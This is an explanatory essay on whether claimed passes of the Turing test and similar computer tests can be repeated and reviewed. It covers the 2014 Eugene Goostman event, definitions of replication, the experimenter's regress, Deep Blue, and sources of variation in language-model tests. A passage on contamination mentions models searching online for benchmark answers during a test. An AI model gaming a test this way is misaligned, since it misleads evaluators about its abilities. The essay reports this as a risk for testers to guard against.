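# Repeatability and Peer Review of Claims That a Computer Has Passed an Intelligence Test

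## The claim that a machine has passed, and the demand to repeat and review it

On 7 June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, organisers from the University of Reading announced that a computer program had passed the Turing test for the first time. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a person converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. It is the best-known behavioural test of machine intelligence. People had announced passes before 2014 and have announced more since, usually based on one event or one set of runs. In most experimental sciences, other people would first have to repeat such a surprising result, and experts would have to review it. Within days of the Reading announcement, critics were asking why this had not happened.

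The program was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot (a program written to hold a typed conversation). Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. The organisers described the event in the University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). Thirty interrogators, whom the organisers called judges, took part in a three-party form of the test. In each round, an interrogator typed to two hidden witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and had five minutes in total for both. Each interrogator played one round with each of the five chatbots, making 150 rounds and 300 conversations. Interrogators could raise any topic, and John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, adjudicated.

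Ten of the 30 interrogators failed to mark Goostman as a machine, and the organisers announced that it had convinced 33% of them that it was human. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) later reported that some of the ten had answered "unsure". Under the criterion in the press release, a machine passed if interrogators mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Kevin Warwick, the professor who led the event, expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He answered that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, was independently verified, and put no limits on what anyone could ask.

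### What the critics answered

The technology site Techdirt, in *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014), objected that "you don't get to run a single test with judges that you picked" and then declare an achievement, a point it credited to the entrepreneur Chris Dixon. It added that anyone would wait for peer review and repeat tests under other circumstances if the claim were about nuclear fusion or a cure for cancer.

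Parts of this complaint are stronger than others. The organisers chose the interrogators, but they do not seem to have chosen them for gullibility. In *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014), her record of the event, the organiser Huma Shah lists computer scientists, mathematicians, students, journalists, a vet and a member of the House of Lords. They were a mixed group of volunteers, though not a random sample. The event was also not quite a single test, since the same team had run Goostman in 2008 and 2012. On peer review, a defender of the event replied in Techdirt's comments that academics from several universities had monitored the methods and the scoring, and that this was peer review. Monitoring is less than peer review, because a monitor in the room can confirm only that the rules were followed and the score sheets were added up correctly. Whether ten score sheets out of 30 justify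 the words "passed the Turing test" is a separate question, and on the day of the announcement no outside expert had yet had a written report to judge.

Other critics questioned the chatbot directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, asked the version then available on the web some simple questions. When asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4 ...", and it gave the same answer to a later question about ants. Vladimir Veselov, one of Goostman's creators, was more modest than the press release in a comment that Aaronson passed on. He acknowledged that the conditions of the contest had made things simpler and called the result "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

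There is also some doubt about what the organisers set out to test. The New Scientist article *No SkyNet* (2014) quotes an invitation in which Shah told a prospective interrogator that the purpose was not to find out whether a machine could pass 30%, especially as one had already reached 50% in 1991. A pass criterion carries most weight when the testers commit to it in advance, but here an organiser played down the threshold before the event and the press release then made it the headline. This does not show that anyone invented the rule afterwards, because Shah's invitation had already called 30% "one interpretation of Turing test success", but the 1991 result makes the claim "for the very first time" hard to defend.

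### Turing's game and his forecast

The 30% figure comes from a sentence of Turing's that was not about passing. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and he replaced it with a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a version in which an interrogator sits in a separate room from a person and a machine and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, then must say which is the person. The machine's task is to mislead the interrogator, while the person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Because the interrogator knows from the start that one of the two is a machine, the game is much harder for a program than fooling somebody who suspects nothing.

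Turing then forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling which witness was which. The organisers took this to mean that a machine passes if interrogators are wrong at least 30% of the time.

As Aaronson objected, Turing never made that number a condition of passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges are all adjustable, and that Turing fixed them only for his forecast. The arithmetic also supports the objection. In a three-party game, an interrogator who tosses a coin is right half the time. If a machine exactly fulfilled the forecast, interrogators would be right seven times in ten, and it would be odd to call a machine indistinguishable from a human when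 people pick it out that often.

Turing's later remarks support both sides. Warwick and Shah quote him as saying that "a considerable portion of a jury", made up of people who are not experts on machines, must fall for the pretence. That standard is looser than requiring judges to do no better than chance, and it is the best support the organisers have. But Dan Falk, in Smithsonian magazine's *The Turing Test Measures Something, But It’s Not “Intelligence”*, recalls that in 1952 Turing told a BBC interviewer it would be 100 years before a machine passed. If Turing expected the 70% figure by about 2000 and a pass only by about 2050, he can hardly have thought they were the same event, unless he had changed his mind in between.

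Twenty of the 30 interrogators (67%) correctly identified Goostman as a machine. On a generous reading, the chatbot had reached the level Turing forecast, about fourteen years late, but not the level at which people cannot tell it from a human. The comparison with a coin toss is only approximate, because the score sheets let an interrogator call both witnesses human, or neither.

Those 20 also had little time. Falk, who was an interrogator at the same team's event in 2012, found that five minutes went by fast, and argued that a short conversation favours the machine because a chatbot gives itself away gradually. In 2014 the five minutes covered two conversations. A commenter on Techdirt who claimed to have been one of the interrogators complained about built-in delays in the computer's replies, too little time to think of questions, and some confusion about the rules. The same commenter thought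 other parts of the test were quite solid, especially the freedom to ask anything. The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the 30 interrogators, reported in Communications of the ACM (2014) that unmasking one of the chatbots had been a "piece of cake". Mols accepted that Goostman had met the 30% rule, but thought the test was too vague to be scientific.

### How much 30 interrogators can show

Even if 30% had been the right bar, ten out of 30 clears it by only one person, since the rule required more than 30% and nine out of 30 is exactly 30%. This raises the question of how much such a result depends on who happened to turn up.

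An event of this size is too small to distinguish a program just above the bar from one just below it. The following figures treat the interrogators as independent draws from a large population. If Goostman's true win rate in that population (the share of games in which people take the machine for the human) was exactly 30%, it did not deserve to pass, but it would still have scored ten or more out of 30 about 41% of the time. With a true rate of 25%, it would have done so about one time in five. A chatbot with a true rate of 40% would have failed in more than one event out of six. For ten successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 19% to about 51%.

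The earlier results show the same thing. Shah's record gives Goostman 25% at Reading in 2008, 29.17% at Bletchley Park in 2012 and one third in 2014, and she presents the last figure as an improvement. The difference between 2012 and 2014 is about four percentage points. If roughly 30 interrogators scored the chatbot each time, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.31 × 0.69 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 0.12,

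or 12 points, three times the difference itself. Two runs of an unchanged program would differ by this much more often than not. (The number for 2012 was probably smaller than 30, because no whole number of people out of 30 makes 29.17%. Seven out of 24 does, and the standard error then rises to about 13 points.) Goostman may have improved between the two events, since Veselov's team had reworked the part of the program that manages dialogue, but these figures cannot show it. They give no better reason to say that it failed in 2012 and passed in 2014.

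Older passes have the same weakness. A chatbot called PC Therapist fooled five of ten interrogators in 1991, and another, Cleverbot, reached 59.3% in 2011 in a vote that included a live audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups both with Goostman as small trials whose results are "not reliably projectible", meaning that none gave strong grounds for a conclusion about the average interrogator. Cleverbot also competed at the Royal Society in 2014, where its win rate was 7%, though the format was different and the program may have been too. Still, anyone who had treated 59.3% from one event as Cleverbot's general success rate would have been badly wrong about the 2014 result.

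### What would count as repeating it

Techdirt wanted repeat tests "under other circumstances". Scientific bodies have written definitions that address which circumstances may change and who should repeat the test. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest learned society in computing, distinguishes three kinds of repetition by whether the team is the same and whether the set-up is the same.

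| Term | Who repeats | What stays the same | What it would have meant for Goostman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | The system and the whole test | The Reading organisers run the June 2014 version again under the same rules and get a similar win rate |
| Reproducibility | A different team | The system and the test materials | Another university obtains that version and the organisers' protocol and gets a similar win rate |
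| Replicability | A different team | The system and the question asked about it | Another university designs its own Turing test, finds its own interrogators and human witnesses, and gets a consistent result |

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines the two terms differently from the ACM. In the report, reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data with the same code and methods of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. If a second university tested Goostman under the Reading protocol with 30 new interrogators, the ACM would call a matching result a reproduction, but the National Academies would call it a replication because the new verdicts are new data. Reproduction in the National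 Academies' sense would take much less work, since it would only involve checking whether the original score sheets add up to 33%. The ACM swapped its own definitions of the two words in 2020.

The ACM's scheme is more useful for tests of computer systems because it requires people to specify the system and set-up. When the organisers announced the 2014 result, nobody had repeated it in any of the scheme's three senses. The same team had run the 2008 and 2012 events, but both the program and the test had changed since then. In *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, Shah, Warwick and colleagues describe the Bletchley Park event as 180 tests, some with two hidden witnesses and some with one, designed to find out which format is harder for machines. Aaronson's conversation comes nearest to an outside replication, since it had a new interrogator and new questions. But it was only one conversation,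 and he noted that the version on the web might not be the latest. A Techdirt commenter demanded that Warwick publish the source code so that independent researchers could run the chatbot in their own laboratories with their own interrogators, which is a fair statement of what reproducibility needs.

Goostman relied heavily on prepared replies and stock evasions. Most claims of this kind now concern language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. These models have done far better than Goostman in Turing tests. A language model's prompt is the text it receives before or during a test, including any instructions on how to behave. Many of the newer claims are based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, instead of a conversation.

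### Three claims inside "it passed"

Some of the quarrel over Goostman arose because people meant different things by "it passed". The phrase can mean that ten of 30 interrogators failed to identify the chatbot on certain days in June 2014, that the chatbot can generally achieve this with other interrogators on other days, or that it is intelligent or thinks. The press release reported the ten interrogators and announced a historic milestone in artificial intelligence, and many readers probably inferred the other two claims.

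The claim about June 2014 concerns a past event, so no later test can confirm or refute it. If another university had tested Goostman the following month and it had scored 10%, ten people in London would still have failed to mark it as a machine. Score sheets, transcripts, and an adjudicator who watched the event and checked the scores can support such a claim. A reviewer with access to this evidence can help check the claim, and so can anyone who repeats the count, which is reproduction in the National Academies' sense. None of the critics cited here disputed the count.

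Repetition matters most for the claim about general ability. Turing's forecast concerned an average interrogator, and 30 volunteers are evidence about that person only so far as other groups would give similar verdicts. Finding out requires testing other groups, preferably with another team in charge. Reviewers can check whether the sample was large enough and whether the criterion was set before the data came in, and the calculation above suggests what they would have said. The evidence needed also depends on how much ability is claimed. Aaronson's exchange about camels refutes the claim that Goostman can hold its own against whatever a person may ask, but not the claim that a third of ordinary people fail to spot it in five shared minutes, since two thirds spotted it anyway and Aaronson is far from an ordinary interrogator. The broader claim is closer to what some defenders of the test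 have in mind. According to *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, the test requires a system that can do anything an ordinary person can do, at any time and for as long as one likes, and the percentage of interrogators fooled after five minutes is irrelevant. That claim would need many more repetitions, and far more varied ones.

Repetition alone cannot settle whether Goostman is intelligent. Techdirt called it "just a chatbot" and denied that fooling people is evidence of intelligence at all, an objection that would be no stronger or weaker if ten laboratories had each found a win rate of 33%. Reviewers can examine the argument from the score to the conclusion, but they will bring their own views of what intelligence is, and experts disagree about that. An essay in Communications of the ACM calls Turing's choice of the imitation game arbitrary and asks for a serious discussion of what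 should count as an intelligence test. It proposes treating the statement that a machine is intelligent as a theory and trying to falsify it. On this approach, a pass supports the theory only to the extent that the test would have exposed a machine without intelligence. If Goostman was such a machine, as its critics held, the Royal Society test failed to expose it in ten games out of 30.

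## What it means to repeat a test of a computer system

One possible objection to asking for more games is that nobody can repeat a Turing test. The Royal Society event took place on particular days, and its 30 interrogators typed whatever occurred to them. A second event would have different interrogators and questions, and the program would probably have changed by then. If repeating a test means holding the same test again, the second event would be a new test with its own result, just as each election is a new election.

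This is a fair description of the event, but it doesn't address the claim that the machine can generally do as well with other interrogators. Brian Nosek and Timothy Errington of the Center for Open Science, which coordinates large replication projects, make this point about science in general in *What is replication?* (2020). Every study takes place at a certain time of day, at a certain point in history and with a certain sample, yet researchers rarely limit their conclusions to those conditions, which would make every scientific claim a claim about a past event.

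Something changes between any two experiments, just as interrogators, questions and programs change between tests of a computer. *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research* gives the example of a team that repeats its own experiment on the same animals. Even then, the second experiment happens later, so it also tests whether the result holds over time. Computer programs are easier to keep unchanged than animals. An animal is older at the second test and may remember the first, whereas a chatbot restored from a saved copy is identical to the original. To make the same program available for another test, Goostman's developers only had to keep the June 2014 version.

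A repeat needs to match the original test only in the respects that matter to the claim, not in every respect, as the objection assumes. No experiment meets that stricter standard. Nosek and Errington give the example of the time of day, which is probably irrelevant to a study of personality and parenting but may be critical to a study of the body's daily rhythms. In a Turing test, the number of minutes presumably matters and the colour of the screen presumably does not. The objection is right that somebody has to decide which differences matter, and people who announce a pass often leave this open.

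### Which parts to keep and which to draw again

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, defines a replication as an experiment that draws new samples of the original experiment's random factors to show how reliable the original was. Statisticians call a component of an experiment a random factor if it stands for a larger population, and a fixed factor if it stands only for itself. If a psychologist tests 40 students to learn about people in general, the students are a random factor, because the psychologist could have tested 40 others.

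A Turing test can therefore be repeated with new interrogators, who make the repeat informative. Whether the prompt and the model may also change depends on the claim, as the following table shows for a narrow claim and a broad one.

| Part of the test | "This version passes with this prompt" | "Language models pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | Draw afresh from the same population | Draw afresh, from other populations and languages too |
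| Human witnesses | Draw afresh from the same population | Draw afresh, to match the interrogators |
| Questions | Draw afresh under the same rules | Draw afresh under any fair rules |
| Model outputs | Draw afresh: the model must write new replies | Draw afresh |
| Prompt | Keep fixed, word for word | Draw afresh, from different writers |
| Model version | Keep fixed | Draw afresh, from different developers |

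Outputs have their own row because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a team showed saved conversations to new interrogators, it would learn how other people judge those conversations, but not how the model would do in a new one. New interrogators in a Turing test bring new questions, but a benchmark has a fixed list, so rerunning it shows only how the model does on those questions. If the claim is about mathematical reasoning, the list is a sample of possible problems, and a repeat needs new ones.

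The broad claim that "language models pass" is also ambiguous. It can mean that at least one model has the ability, in which case one well-tested success is enough, even if other models fail. It can also mean that models of this kind generally have the ability. Testing that would require a varied set of models and prompts, but researchers have good reason to pick the strongest model they can get, and its results are weak evidence about the others.

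Nosek and Errington instead define a replication by what its possible results would mean, without listing components. A study is a replication of a claim if a consistent result would raise confidence in the claim and a conflicting one would lower it. They call a study that could only raise confidence in the claim a generalizability test, not a replication, because people would attribute a failure to the new conditions and keep believing the original result.

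Whether a study repeats an earlier test depends on which claim is being checked, as a recent Turing test in Finland shows. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. Earlier studies in which models passed had used participants in the United States, the English language, and an elaborate prompt written by the researchers. The Finnish study changed all three. The model wrote its own prompt from the same description of the experiment that the human participants received, so that other teams could follow the procedure without inventing a character for the machine. In a preregistration, a dated statement of what they expected, Segersven and Henttonen predicted that interrogators would do better than chance, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the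 formal language. The interrogators did no better than chance, with 17 of 36 final verdicts correct, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest advantage for them.

If the model had failed in Finnish, there would have been little reason to doubt the earlier results in English. The Finnish study was therefore a generalizability test for the claim that particular models pass among English speakers in the United States. But a failure would have counted against the claim that the best language models pass in any major language, so for that claim the same 36 games were a replication. Machery's rule leads to a similar answer, because language is a fixed factor in the first claim and a random factor in the second.

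Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, calls Machery's proposal a misleading "semantic shift" and defends the usual distinction between direct replications, which follow the original closely, and conceptual ones, which test the same idea by other means. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, find Machery's account too restrictive about what people may generalise from a replication, and otherwise not much different from existing accounts that sort replications by function.

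It helps to sort repeats by purpose, because no single repeat can serve every purpose. The psychologist Stefan Schmidt, whose scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, advises changing only the participants to find out whether a result was luck. He would change the setting and the measurements, and keep the participants as similar as possible, to find out whether it came from a quirk of the set-up or from fraud. Repeating the Goostman test with 30 new interrogators under identical rules would have tested for luck. Testing whether the delayed replies or the shared five minutes had helped Goostman would have required different software and a different timetable. If a team had changed the interrogators, software and timetable all at once and Goostman had scored 10%, nobody could have known which change explained the score.

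For tests of computer systems, the timing of the decision about what counts as a repeat matters more than which of these accounts people use. Once a result is known, anyone who dislikes it can find a difference between the two tests and say that the second was not a proper repeat. Nosek and Errington propose committing beforehand to take every outcome seriously. A claimant could do this by filling in a table like the one above before anyone else runs the test.

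### When the repeat fails

If a second laboratory runs the test and the machine fails, either the original claim was wrong or the second laboratory ran the test badly, and the score does not show which. After years of fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the sociologist Harry Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress.

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar, which was supposed to vibrate as they passed. According to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's book *Changing Order*, Weber reported about seven signals a day. Six other detectors found nothing, but Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his own critics found fault with five of them. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, argues that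 experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done one properly is that it gives the right result. That sign is useless when people disagree about what the right result is. Researchers needed a good detector to find out whether the waves existed, but they could not tell whether a detector was good without already knowing whether there were waves for it to find.

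Tests of language models have the same problem, since a model may do badly only because the tester's prompt was poor. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for outside testers in 2026. The guidance, *Best Practice*, warns that a prompt that does not suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. This advice is sound, but it lets any claimant answer a failed repeat by saying that the other team used the wrong prompt. That reply is hard to refute, because the most convincing evidence that a prompt was good enough is that the model did well with it.

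Sceptics can likewise attribute a pass to the way the test was run. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) gave interrogators as long as they wanted with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and only one mistook it for the human. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other teams have reported passes. A defender of those passes could answer that GPT-4-Turbo was several generations old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026. Both explanations are reasonable, and comparing the results will not decide between them.

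One way out of the regress is calibration, which means testing the instrument on an input for which the correct reading is already known. Some of Weber's critics fed electrical pulses into their detectors, persuaded him to do the same, and seemed to find that theirs were at least as sensitive as his. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin, Collins's main opponent in this debate, holds that such checks give scientists rational grounds for judging an experiment without appealing to its disputed result. Collins replied that calibration assumes the substitute signal acts on the detector as the real one would, and one physicist did object that a pulse at one end of a bar is not the same as a wave passing through all of it.

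Turing tests can use the same kind of check, and some recent ones have included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators cannot tell that ELIZA is a machine, their verdicts on a modern model are of little use. Yet Temtsin and colleagues note that ELIZA did better in one earlier test than chatbots built on language models. Those interrogators may have been poor judges, or they may have expected a machine to sound fluent and helpful, which ELIZA does not. Including a familiar machine therefore helps to calibrate the interrogators, but interpreting the results still takes judgement.

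Calibration can also be circular. The International Network advises testers to check, on a small set of trial items, that their results roughly match the developer's published scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate any large discrepancy. This catches broken set-ups. But if the developer's score is the claim under test, adjusting the set-up until the scores match does not confirm it. It is safer to calibrate on a different benchmark, whose results nobody disputes, and then leave the set-up unchanged.

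Some such disputes end when people discover a condition that nobody had thought to mention, and Collins's argument does not rule this out. Nosek and Errington describe how Otto Loewi found evidence from frogs' hearts that nerves signal with chemicals, and how he and others then failed to repeat the result. It turned out that he had first used winter frogs, whose hearts respond differently from those of summer frogs. The philosopher Uljana Feest sees a similar pattern in research on the "Mozart effect", the supposed benefit of Mozart's music for spatial ability. When repeats failed, the original researcher answered that the effect applied only to certain spatial abilities. This had been an unstated assumption, which people could now test. By the same reasoning, the disagreement about time limits should lead someone to test one model with the same prompt, with and without a limit.

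Even failures that settle nothing individually can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a calculation by Brian Earp and David Trafimow that uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds after a failed repeat = odds before × P(failure if the claim is true) / P(failure if the claim is false)

Earp and Trafimow imagine an admirer of the original researcher who thinks the claim is 50 times more likely to be true than false. If a repeat is half as likely to fail when the claim is true as when it is false, one failure lowers the odds to 25 to 1. In their example, ten failures, each 0.5 to 0.8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, lower the odds to 0.54 to 1, so the admirer now thinks the claim is probably false.

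The ratio depends on how good the repeat was. A laboratory that improvises its own prompt might well fail whether or not the claim is true. With a ratio of 0.9, that failure would lower the admirer's odds only from 50:1 to 45:1. A large test with the same model and prompt is much less likely to fail if the claim is true. With a ratio of 0.05, a single failure would lower the odds from 50:1 to 2.5:1.

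### Deep Blue, which nobody reran

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a match in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 in Philadelphia the year before, and IBM had reworked the machine between the two matches. The result of the 1997 match, one of the most famous tests of a computer against a human mind, rests on six games.

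Kasparov was suspicious of the second game. Deep Blue had played a quiet bishop move when it could have won two pawns, and he and many others thought the move too subtle for a computer. He alleged that a strong human player had intervened. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the IBM team, said the machine had received no human help during the games.

People asked for three different things. Kasparov wanted the computer's logs, above all for the second game, and another match. Lev Alburt, a former US champion, dismissed the match as a show and wanted to see Deep Blue play someone else. He was willing to bet $10,000 that it would lose to Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top 50.

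These requests concerned different claims. The logs were evidence of whether the program had chosen its own moves in the original match. A new match against Kasparov would have tested whether Deep Blue was really the better player. The score alone was weak evidence of that, because Deep Blue would have won a six-game match about 39% of the time even if the two had been equally strong, with half their games ending in draws. Alburt's proposal would have tested a broader claim. Kasparov had prepared for a computer and was plainly rattled by it, and a machine that can beat a rattled champion might conceivably lose to a calm opponent of lower rank.

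IBM was slow to open its records. During the match, its programmers agreed to seal the daily printouts but did not promise to show them to Kasparov. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report, says IBM officials agreed the day before the last game to leave a copy of the logs with a neutral party. After the game, they said they would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public, though Tan thought scientific journals might eventually publish portions. IBM later put the logs on its website.

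IBM declined the new match. Keene (1997) reported in *Blue funk*, a chess column in The Spectator, that IBM had retired Deep Blue from chess and given it data on finance, investment and medicine to analyse. An IBM spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on."

The logs could settle less than Kasparov may have hoped, and they could not show what would have happened in a seventh game. A record of the program rating the bishop move highest before playing it would be good evidence against human interference. But a log kept by one party is only as trustworthy as that party, which is why a sealed copy held by a neutral party mattered at the time. A stronger check would have been to set up the same position on the same machine and see what it played, but this was no longer possible after IBM retired the machine. Even then, a different move would not have proved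 cheating, since a machine with many processors searching under a time limit may not choose the same move twice.

Other sciences have sometimes accepted results without a repeat. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke demonstrated his vacuum pump before large audiences, and people believed him although hardly anyone else could have built one. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the public performances probably explain why. Deep Blue's audience was far larger, and anyone can still play through the games. But unlike the pump's spectators, who saw the effect in dispute, those watching Deep Blue in New York saw its moves but not how it had arrived at them.

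The broad claim that a computer can beat the best human chess player no longer depends on Deep Blue. Other programs have since done it, including Deep Fritz, which beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. That match replicated the result with a new machine and a new champion, and it made the suspicions about the 1997 match largely irrelevant to what computers can do. But it did not show that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov in 1997.

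### Why the same prompt gives different replies

A language model today may give a different reply when someone repeats a test, even if nobody has changed anything. Kasparov's supporters did not have this difficulty in mind.

The main reason is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

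pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the software picks the likelier one 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. Small choices like this soon separate two runs. If a reply contains twenty such choices at a temperature of 1, the chance that two runs make all of them the same way is about one in 22,000.

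As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, so a temperature of zero means always choosing the token with the highest score. This should produce the same reply every time, but the International Network tells testers to expect some variation even then, for example because of how providers batch requests.

This happens because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps only three digits can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and a language model adds up enormous numbers of terms. To save money, a provider's server processes requests from many users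 in one batch. The size of the batch can change how the chips divide up the long sums, and therefore the order in which they add the terms. The tiny difference in the scores usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and every later token then follows from a different text. The tester can't control the size of the batch, because it depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

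A test of a language model can be repeated even though the model's answers vary, provided the claim is about a rate. The win rate or score has to recur, but the exact wording does not, and interrogators do not repeat their questions word for word either. Because the answers vary, however, one run is a sample. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly every time it tries. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6 points, so a second run could easily come out six points higher or lower. A model that always answers the same 70 questions correctly and misses the other 30 has the same average, but its score never changes. A single published score does not distinguish the two models. The Network therefore recommends testing each item several times and stating the uncertainty.

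The rule for counting attempts can affect the result more than random variation does. Some benchmarks give credit if the model succeeds at least once in a certain number of tries. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Two teams could therefore correctly report success rates of 30% and 83% for the same model on the same problem, depending on whether they counted single tries or sets of five.

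### Models that change or disappear

Most people use the leading language models over the internet, on computers that the developer or another company runs. That company decides which versions are available and for how long. When a company withdraws a model, nobody outside it can repeat a test of that version, however carefully the original team described its method. A replication of one Turing test had to use GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the earlier model.

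A change to a model that keeps its name is harder to notice than a withdrawal. Companies that offer the same model may let it read different amounts of text at once, or may store its numbers with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). The International Network warns that such choices can give the same underlying model materially different capabilities. Software faults and changes to a provider's configuration can also weaken a model in ways that an overall score may not show. A second team that gets a lower score may therefore be testing a degraded copy, or a provider may have changed something between the two tests. This is another case of the experimenter's regress, and neither team can inspect the cause.

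The Network asks testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt and all the settings, and to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs. These records let a second team see which parts of the set-up it has matched, but the team still cannot repeat the test on a model that its owner has switched off.

A few developers solve this by letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A laboratory with a copy can run the model years later, and two laboratories can compare their files to confirm that they match. They can also fix the batch size and other settings, which removes much of the unwanted variation. The Turing test that lost access to GPT-4.5 had also included Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, and that model was still available for the replication.

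Testers who have a model's weights may still fail to repeat a test faithfully. According to the Network, those who run a model on their own machines are at particular risk of running it badly, for instance by formatting the conversation in a way the model was not trained on. The largest models also need expensive hardware. The claims that attract the most attention tend to concern commercial systems whose developers do not release the weights, so an outside team can repeat those tests only while the company cooperates.

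### Tests that end up in the training data

Reproducing a benchmark result requires the questions, so researchers publish them. But publication can make the benchmark unreliable for testing later systems. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers. Training a model on this material before testing it, even unintentionally, is called contamination. The International Network lists contamination among the risks to check when choosing a benchmark, and notes that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise a model's score.

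Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a new model could solve 60% of them without memorised answers. If it has memorised the answers to 60 questions, it gets those right along with 60% of the other 140, for a score of 144 out of 200, or 72%. This score is repeatable, but it overstates the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Running the benchmark again will not expose the problem, because the model will still have the 60 answers memorised.

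In Machery's terms, the questions were a sample of all the problems of that kind, but they are no longer a sample for the new model. A model whose training ended before the questions appeared cannot have learned from them, so rerunning the benchmark on that older version is still the same test, provided that the model cannot look things up. The Network also describes models that search online for a benchmark's answers during a test, and recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not require it.

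Although a Turing test has no answer sheet, its transcripts and successful prompts can enter the training data in the same way. Interrogators also learn. Of the people who registered for the Finnish study, 83% said they used language models, which can hardly have been true of the interrogators in 2014. Even so, the Finnish study's interrogators often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were wrong more often than right when they judged by language. Anyone who has read Segersven and Henttonen's paper will be less likely to make that mistake. A new group of interrogators is therefore never quite a sample from the same population, and if a later model fails where ChatGPT 5.2 passed, the reason may be that the interrogators have improved.

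Testers can limit contamination, for example by keeping some questions private. They can also look for it by writing new questions of the same kind and giving the model both sets. If the model in the example scores 72% on the published questions and 60% on the new ones, leaked answers are a likely explanation, but only if the two sets are equally hard. Testers can check this by trying both sets on an older model whose training ended before either set came out, if one is still available.

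## What repeated Turing tests have found

Several Turing tests of language models since 2025 have been much better controlled than the Reading event, but their results seem to contradict each other. Interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and ChatGPT 5.2 when a suitable prompt told the model how to behave, but they were right in 36 of 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo. The teams also used different prompts, interrogators, time limits and pass criteria, so differences between the models may not fully explain the conflicting results.

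### Five minutes with students and online workers

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports by far the most games. Jones and Bergen first published the five-minute results in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and added a longer test for the journal version.

The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid volunteers. Each person played four games as an interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then had to name one of them as the human. Some of Goostman's interrogators had answered "unsure", but this test didn't allow that answer. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, and the median conversation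 had eight messages.

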